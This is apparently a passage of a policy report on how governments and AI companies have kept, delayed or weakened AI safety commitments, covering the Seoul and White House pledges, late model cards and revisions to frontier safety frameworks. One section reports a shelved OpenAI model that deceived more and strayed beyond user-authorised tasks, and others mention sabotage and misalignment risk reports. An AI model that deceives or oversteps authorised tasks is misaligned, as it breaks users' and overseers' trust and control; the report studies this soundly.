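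Governments may have delivered networks and reports but not thresholds because they only had to pay for the first two, while a threshold would define when they should stop a company from releasing a product. If so, it is a bad sign for the British argument that no single country can regulate frontier AI, because that argument leaves regulation to international agreement. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to develop a "new global code", and the Commons committee is asking for evidence on a global convention, but neither the code nor the convention is due yet.

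### Failing before adoption and slipping after it

| Commitment | First date | Latest known position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK law on the most powerful models | None | Business secretary rejected it in December 2026 | Not counted |
| UK consultation on that law | End of 2025 | Not published, no new date | Non-delivery |
| Canada's AI and Data Act | None | Lapsed in January 2025 | Not counted |
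| Canada's new AI strategy | End of 2025 | Moved to 2026 | Delay |
| Brazil's AI law | None | Senate approved it; Chamber vote put off to 2026 | Not counted |
| China's general AI law | None | Left the legislative plan in 2025 | Not counted |
| Four narrow Chinese rules | 2022 to 2025 | All applied on their dates | Kept |
| South Korea's AI duties | 22 January 2026 | Applied on that date | Kept |
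| South Korea's fines | 22 January 2026 | Not before January 2027 | Delay |
| Council of Europe convention | None | No ratifications by the end of 2025 | Not counted |
| Scientific report before the next summit | May 2024 | Interim version published on time | Kept |
| Summit in France | November 2024 | Held in February 2025 | Delay |
| Shared risk thresholds | February 2025 | None agreed | Non-delivery |

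Counting each Chinese rule separately, five of the eleven dated commitments slipped, or 45%. Without the Chinese rules it is five of seven.

Neither figure includes the four broad national laws that have not been adopted. Britain, Canada and China dropped theirs, and Brazil's stalled, before any deadline became binding. Among the national rules that governments did adopt, all the duties started on time and only South Korea's fines were postponed. The EU and Colorado, by contrast, adopted ambitious laws and later postponed them. Critics in all these places raised similar objections about cost and competitiveness, but a slippage rate reflects those objections only where the law had already passed.

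For a planner, failure before adoption is usually worse than postponement because it leaves no new date to plan around, as with the EU's proposed liability directive, which was withdrawn. It can also be harder to notice. Canada's bill lapsed on a known day, but in Britain the main warning was a change in ministers' answers, from "shortly" to "later this year" to a refusal to speculate.

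## Do AI companies do what they promised governments?

As far as outsiders can tell, AI companies have done roughly half of what they promised governments. Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Judging by what they had published by the end of 2024, they had done 53% of what those commitments asked for. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, some of them the same, promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the following February. Nine did, a tenth published a draft, and six published nothing that met the description. Some companies have also released new models weeks before publishing the results of their safety tests.

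### What companies promised the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed in July 2023. Eight more followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. attack their own models to find dangerous flaws, which is known as red-teaming
2. share information about risks with governments and each other
3. protect their model weights
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
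5. mark AI-generated sound and images
6. report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests
7. research the risks that AI poses to society
8. use AI to work on society's greatest challenges

The companies said they would follow the eight commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. None had a deadline, so a company could break a commitment but couldn't be late in meeting it. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so, read literally, it did not apply to a company that never surpassed those models.

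In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The three indicators for weight security are whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its model weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits which staff can reach the weights. The researchers accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

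Two researchers each scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator independently. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were often worded too vaguely to show whether a company had kept them.

### How the companies scored

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Apple came last at 13%, although it signed a year after the first group.

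This report uses an average of 53%, rounded from the 53.3% in the study's results section. The 53.3% figure also matches the averages printed for the separate groups of signatories. The abstract gives 54% in one version of the study and 53% in another, and the printed scores for individual companies average between 52% and 53%.

The weight security score also differs between the abstract (17%) and the results (22.9%). Only the lower figure is possible. A score of 22.9% would require 11 of the 48 available points (three indicators for each of 16 companies). But 11 companies scored zero, and none of the other five met all three indicators, so those five could have earned at most two points each, or ten in total.

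The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated content. Many companies got credit automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had clearly arranged to share non-public information with the government. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models.

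### What a zero means

A company that scored zero on weight security may still have done the work, because it has good reason not to publish details that could help a thief. The 17% is therefore a minimum for what companies did, like Stanford's figures for US agencies. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to meet two of the three indicators, so companies can evidently disclose something without compromising security. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero also develop few models of their own, so they had less to protect.

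The sixth commitment is different because the companies promised to publish safety evaluations, so a company that published none broke it.

Some scores may be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the same goal. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

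The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic were already red-teaming their models before they signed. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to know what each company did beforehand, or compare it with similar companies that didn't sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done about each commitment, partly to make any change in behaviour visible.

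Only some of this has become easier to check since 2024. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum said members had done so. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, the Forum did not say which companies had shared information or about what kinds of incident.

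### What companies promised at Seoul

The signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France held on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework must set out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, how the company will keep risks below them, and what it will do if a model reaches one.

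A company might set its threshold at a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. It must then test for that ability before releasing a model. If the model has it, the company must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions, and check that they bring the risk back below the threshold. If no safeguards can do that, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

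The text lets each company set its own thresholds and judge whether a model has reached them. A company's approach "may evolve in the future" if the company explains the change publicly, and several companies have since used that freedom to weaken their promises to pause.

Four more companies joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. Officials added them to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It is therefore fairer to judge only the original 16 on whether they met the deadline.

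### Who published a framework

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps the most widely used list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In late 2025, the list showed the following.

| | Original 16 | Later four | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Published something else | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Published nothing | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The ten original signatories with a framework are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither document was the promised plan for severe risks. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing.

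All ten frameworks were published by the summit, some only a few days before it, but xAI's was a draft that applied to unspecified future models. xAI said it would finish a revised version within three months, but it missed that deadline too and published the revision on 20 August 2025. That was 456 days after the Seoul announcement instead of 265, a schedule ratio of 1.72.

The deadline seems to have made a difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced over half of the twelve frameworks in 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had already counted twelve that March. Most therefore appeared within about three months around the summit. METR still counted twelve in December, so companies that missed the deadline apparently felt little pressure to catch up.

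The latest evidence shows no improvement. The Future of Life Institute checked seven of the 20 signatories in June 2026, and Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. METR's list is still the most recent source on the other four companies without one. The best estimate is therefore still 12 of 20, although a smaller company could have published a framework without attracting much notice.

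Mistral says the institute's approach penalises companies that release their model weights openly, and it told Axios that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Axios also cautions that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk, which is a reason to treat its grades with some care. But whether a framework exists is a matter of fact, and the Seoul text makes no exception for open models. Meta published a framework while releasing its weights openly.

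### Why the counts differ

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reached a harsher result nine days after the deadline. It said that ten of the original 16 companies had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, press release published by Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). It gave six an F and gave Anthropic the best grade, a B-.

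METR checks whether a company has published a policy on severe risks, while the Midas Project checks whether that policy does everything the Seoul text requires. Meta and xAI therefore appear on METR's list but fail the Midas Project's assessment. METR says that listing a policy is not an endorsement. The Midas Project also found that risk thresholds were vague across all the companies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) supports that criticism. It graded the twelve frameworks and found their commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether companies had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54%.

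Assessments sometimes differ even on whether a framework exists. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR listed no framework for the company, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. By July 2026 the institute had changed its entry to "not published".

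The institute's entries on implementation are even less reliable because they depend partly on the companies' own answers. Based on xAI's answers, the institute recorded in 2025 that the company had substantially implemented its framework. xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey, and the institute lowered its entry to "in progress".

The rate of slippage among the original 16 depends on which test is applied.

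| Test | Slipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any framework by the summit, including a draft | 6 of 16 | 38% |
| A finished framework by the summit | 7 of 16 | 44% |
| Every part of the commitment, as judged by the Midas Project | 10 of 16 | 63% |

The middle row best fits the scoring rules used here, because the companies promised to publish a framework and a draft is not yet a framework. The last row is more useful to a planner who needs the frameworks to restrain companies. All three figures cover only companies that chose to sign, which excludes DeepSeek and Alibaba, the developers of some of China's best models.

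### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

A *model card* (also called a *system card*) covers a single model, unlike a framework, and reports how that model did in the company's tests. Google researchers helped introduce model cards in 2019, and the best recent ones are hundreds of pages long.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In early April, Google said that the release was experimental, that a card would follow when the model became generally available, and that it had already tested the model for safety. The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long and contained little information about dangerous capabilities. Google published a fuller version later that month.

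That August, 60 members of the British Parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety evaluations, and to say which governments and independent testers had examined each model, and when. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks, some of them by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

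Both sides can find support in the Seoul text. It requires companies to assess risks before deployment, which Google said it had done. It also requires "public transparency" about how they carry out their commitments, but sets no deadline. The White House commitments were more specific, since Google had promised reports on all significant new models within their scope, but they set no deadline either. Google's reply mainly addressed whether the testing had taken place, while much of the complaint was about how long the public had to wait for the results.

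The missing date makes the case hard to score. Under the rules used here, the card was not formally late. But a card published three weeks after the release is much less useful, because millions of people may already be using the model by the time outside researchers can point out a test the company forgot. Calling a release "experimental" doesn't reduce that risk if anyone can use the model.

### Other late reports

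Google was not the only company to publish late in 2025, and its own later record was better.

| Model or product | Released | Safety report | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | 23 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | 22 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | 42 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | 0 |
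| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | 0 |

OpenAI first released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, to customers on its most expensive plan, so fewer people had it before the system card came out. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. That may have been fair, but it shows that a company can avoid a report by deciding that a release falls outside the promise. The lack of a report for Grok 4 is harder to excuse, because xAI presented it as the most intelligent model in the world. Researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI for not publishing one.

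These cases attracted attention because something had gone wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often reports are late. Anthropic, for instance, published its system card for Claude Opus 4 the day it released the model in May 2025.

A model card may contain little safety information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical information in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories were often present in fewer than half. It found OpenAI's safety evaluations for GPT-5 the most extensive among the leading developers.

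### Do reports now accompany releases?

For American companies, the evidence from 2026 is encouraging but incomplete. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that compares companies' disclosures, has collected cards for many of the year's models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The collection shows that these companies still publish reports, but not how soon after each model's release the report appeared.

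The evidence on timing is clearer for China, where companies rarely publish safety results by launch. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match published safety results to only 31 of them. Nine models, or 1.1%, had results available at or before launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing them.

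Those figures don't measure how often companies broke their promises, because only two of the nine companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, had signed the Seoul commitments, and the review includes models released years before the summit. Many of the 857 models were probably also too weak to count as frontier models. But the figures do suggest that planners can expect little safety reporting where most companies have made no such promise.

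The main change for American developers is that, since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required them to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. A delay like Gemini 2.5 Pro's could now break the law.

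## How have companies changed their own safety policies?

Leading AI companies have mostly kept the safeguards they already built, but have weakened their promises about what they would do as models became more dangerous. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided theirs, according to the Future of Life Institute. Companies still sometimes hold models back. OpenAI shelved one in September 2026 after poor results in alignment tests, and Anthropic announced a delay to its next model that November.

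### Anthropic's if-then policy

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research group.

The policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and it required better filters against misuse and better protection of the model's weights. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment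 not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. It left the higher levels, where its promises would be hardest to keep, largely undefined and hoped to fill them in once it knew more.

Anthropic's policy always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, broadened it. The new version allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause" that made all the commitments conditional in principle.

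Anthropic also relaxed some smaller requirements. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had fallen short during the policy's first year, including finishing one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and omitting basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities from some tests. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that a shorter one led to rushed work. The three-day delay was trivial, but doubling the interval diluted the commitment, even if the tests improved. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

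### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, though it had not confirmed this. This is the best example of the if-then design working. The new safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that check questions and answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop them.

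Eight days before activating ASL-3, however, Anthropic narrowed its security standard. Version 2.2 of the policy no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, or against any insider working for a foreign state. The previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk, because ASL-3 was mainly meant to address misuse by large numbers of people. That may be right, but the standard Anthropic met was easier than the one it had previously set.

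In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors, a total of 133 million (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The company had not noticed this earlier, and it revised its February assessment of the risk. A planner who checked only whether the policy still required classifiers would have scored this commitment as fully kept.

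### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and rewrote the whole policy.

| Subject | Before | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Security against state-level theft | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
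| Overall risk assessment | Reports on particular capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Required safeguards for the next levels | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Outside review | Some expert input | A full public review in limited cases |

In one of the two situations, Anthropic has a clear lead. It has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though the delay can end if it loses its lead. In the other situation, every rival with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic must delay until it matches their overall level of safety.

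The policy no longer obliges Anthropic to stop in the case that worries most people, where several companies are close together and some are careless. Version 3.1, of April 2026, clarified that Anthropic is still free to stop.

Anthropic's strictest concrete security requirement had been roughly Security Level 4 on a scale developed by RAND, a US research organisation. That level would protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic now recommends it to the whole industry but doesn't promise to reach it alone. This weakens a future commitment, since the company had not yet put such protection in place.

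Version 3.0 also changed the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to write a case showing how it had reduced the risks. The new threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic had written that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the old threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

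The timing looks suspicious, although Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for changes for about a year. Anthropic has since revised the research threshold twice more. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision specified that the company would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it, leaving overall progress constant.

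### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that one careful company can't control the total risk. It says that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company conceded in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

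Anthropic also found that its thresholds were less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company could still add safeguards as a precaution, but it had only weak evidence to persuade rivals or governments to do the same.

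Anthropic's original plan relied on governments for the later stages. It expected to need some strict safeguards that no company could implement alone, and hoped that by then the dangers would be obvious and governments would help. It has since written that government action on safety "has moved slowly" and that policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also cites RAND's finding that the highest security level, designed to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

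Another reason for the change, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit to a high risk and continue. It therefore has less reason to hide one, but the admission also has far fewer consequences.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

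Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details. They had already thought the company was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an open change to a commitment it wouldn't keep. They also liked the Risk Reports, which explain why Anthropic went ahead with a model and can cover models it uses only internally.

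Their approval is limited because Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It could have promised minimum spending on safety, or required its board to approve the release of highly capable models. If the problem is that no company can act alone, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also fear that other companies will weaken their commitments as Anthropic did, without publishing similar reports.

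In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) argues that Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on. Part of his evidence is what Anthropic's staff used to say. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and cited the commitment in bold type on the second page. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Such assurances helped Anthropic recruit staff and answer people who thought it was making the AI race worse.

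Anthropic can reply that the policy always allowed revisions and included the escape clause, but readers could reasonably think this allowed the company to adjust how it kept the promise, not to abandon it. Not all the critics thezvi quotes want the old policy back. Habryka calls it "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking its word. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, acknowledged that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be.

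The change counts as a reversal despite the escape clause. The clause matters more to planners as a warning, because anyone reading it since 2024 could have seen that the pause depended on what rivals did.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably don't agree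 on what Anthropic should have done instead.

### Have the replacements arrived on time?

Anthropic published its first Risk Report alongside version 3.0 in February. The second came out on 14 August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That was ten days before the six-month limit, so Anthropic has kept this commitment so far. In the second report, the company raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed the gap in the bioweapon classifiers, which suggests that the reports can contain news unwelcome to the company.

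The roadmap also has dates. The table uses those in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), which keeps the earlier versions of each goal.

| Goal | First date | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March | Kept |
| Launch ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects announced on 2 April | Kept |
| Plan a test of extreme security practices | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September and largely completed | Delay |
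| Build a way to check which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Prototype built | Kept |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October | Dilution |
| Outperform outside testers at finding ways past the classifiers | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 | Done early |

Anthropic met three of the five goals that had fallen due, giving it the benefit of the doubt over one day in April. It met four of six counting the goal it finished early. One delayed plan took 181 days instead of 43, a schedule ratio of 4.2, because Anthropic moved staff and resources to more general security improvements. Anthropic retired one goal, which concerned the document describing how it wants its model Claude to behave. It also tested its safety arguments less thoroughly than planned, and stopped routine checks of its training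 data after they found nothing that other reviews had missed.

Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and grades them itself. But they are specific enough that outsiders can see which ones slipped, which was hardly possible when the higher safety levels were undefined. Its main security and monitoring goals are still open. As of 19 October, Anthropic (2026) aimed to centralise records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July.

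External review has started, although the policy requires it only when a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. METR, the testing group, reviewed part of the February report anyway. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response (METR, 2026).

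METR reviewed two parts of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, says that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much greater access to private data for the second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

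Those reviews came 67 and 83 days after the report. The policy didn't require them, so they weren't late, but two or three months is a long time when a company may release several models in a year. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic's public mission, has been able to request an external review. thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

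Anthropic has already weakened one of the new safeguards. In version 3.0, it promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and those staff could object if the public version hid too much. Version 3.4, issued less than five months later, requires the company to share the full text with only 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, and still gives other cleared staff a version with few redactions.

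### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would slow down slightly. It postponed its next model by at least six weeks. It also won't use a model that advances the frontier for research that makes future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

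Accounts differ on what Anthropic postponed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, moved from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes a training delay too, but Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release. The difference matters because a company that pauses only releases can keep using its new models internally to build better ones.

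The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that, according to Parekh, Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that the wait could grow over time. The mathematician and AI risk critic Olle Häggström calls the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

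The delay shows that Anthropic will make some sacrifice without being required to, but not that it would stop for long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, as he promised in September.

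### OpenAI's computing pledge and its shelved model

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over the next four years. It set up a "Superalignment" team to lead the work. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests and never came close to providing the promised share.

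The pledge runs until July 2027, so it has not yet been formally kept or broken. OpenAI could still meet it fairly easily, because it promised a fifth of its 2023 computing capacity. By the company's own figures, its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, so the promised amount was only about 2% of the 2025 total. But OpenAI has not published how much capacity it has used toward the pledge, and it had a well-resourced team for at most ten months of the four years.

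OpenAI published a trial version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It sorted risks into four levels. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing one only if the risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version simplified the levels and dropped persuasion, such as political manipulation, from the framework's main risks. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase overall risk.

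OpenAI has acted on the framework when a model came close to a threshold. In July 2025, as a precaution, it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards. Like Anthropic's activation of safeguards two months earlier, this let the company release its product instead of holding it back.

The stronger test came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly deceived more and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI kept to its own standard even though this meant missing the planned release, and no law or regulator forced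 the decision.

It is less clear how much OpenAI sacrificed by holding the model back. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a new model. Pause commitments were meant for situations where no safe replacement is in sight, and stopping then is much harder than holding back one flawed model. The decision also depended on OpenAI's leaders, who can override the company's internal safety advisory group. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power.

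### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. If a model reached a warning threshold before the right protections were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching a dangerous level without them. In the February 2025 version, Google presented the protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Anthropic made a similar change a year later. In September 2025 Google added risks from harmful manipulation and misaligned models, so the framework covers more dangers but has a weaker commitment to pause.

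In August 2025, Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached the company's early warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and described additional safeguards. The Future of Life Institute still finds it unclear who at Google could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

Meta's February 2025 framework contained one of the plainest commitments to pause. Meta said it would not release a model with "high" risk, and would stop developing one with "critical" risk, until it had reduced the danger. However, a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If people could already cause the same catastrophe using a rival's model, Meta might not have to stop. Meta has since added provisions on losing control of AI, but the institute includes it among the companies that have weakened or voided their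 pledges.

xAI promised less in the first place. Its August 2025 policy, already months late, did set numerical limits, which most companies avoid. One required its models to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. That is easy to check, but a model that lies 45% of the time would pass. By June 2026 the institute found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

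| Company | Early promise in its own policy | Later change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Withdrawn in February 2026, except in two situations | Reversal |
| OpenAI | No release or development above set risk levels | May adjust its requirements if a rival's are weaker | Dilution |
| Google DeepMind | Hold back, or take other steps, if protections aren't ready | May depend on what others do | Dilution |
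| Meta | Stop development at critical risk | Weakened or voided, according to the institute | Dilution |
| xAI | No clear rule for pausing | – | Not counted |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all added conditions about competitors to their safety policies by April 2025, ten months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. So when Williams and Freund said they feared others would follow Anthropic's retreat, their concern was already partly out of date.

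### The Future of Life Institute's verdict

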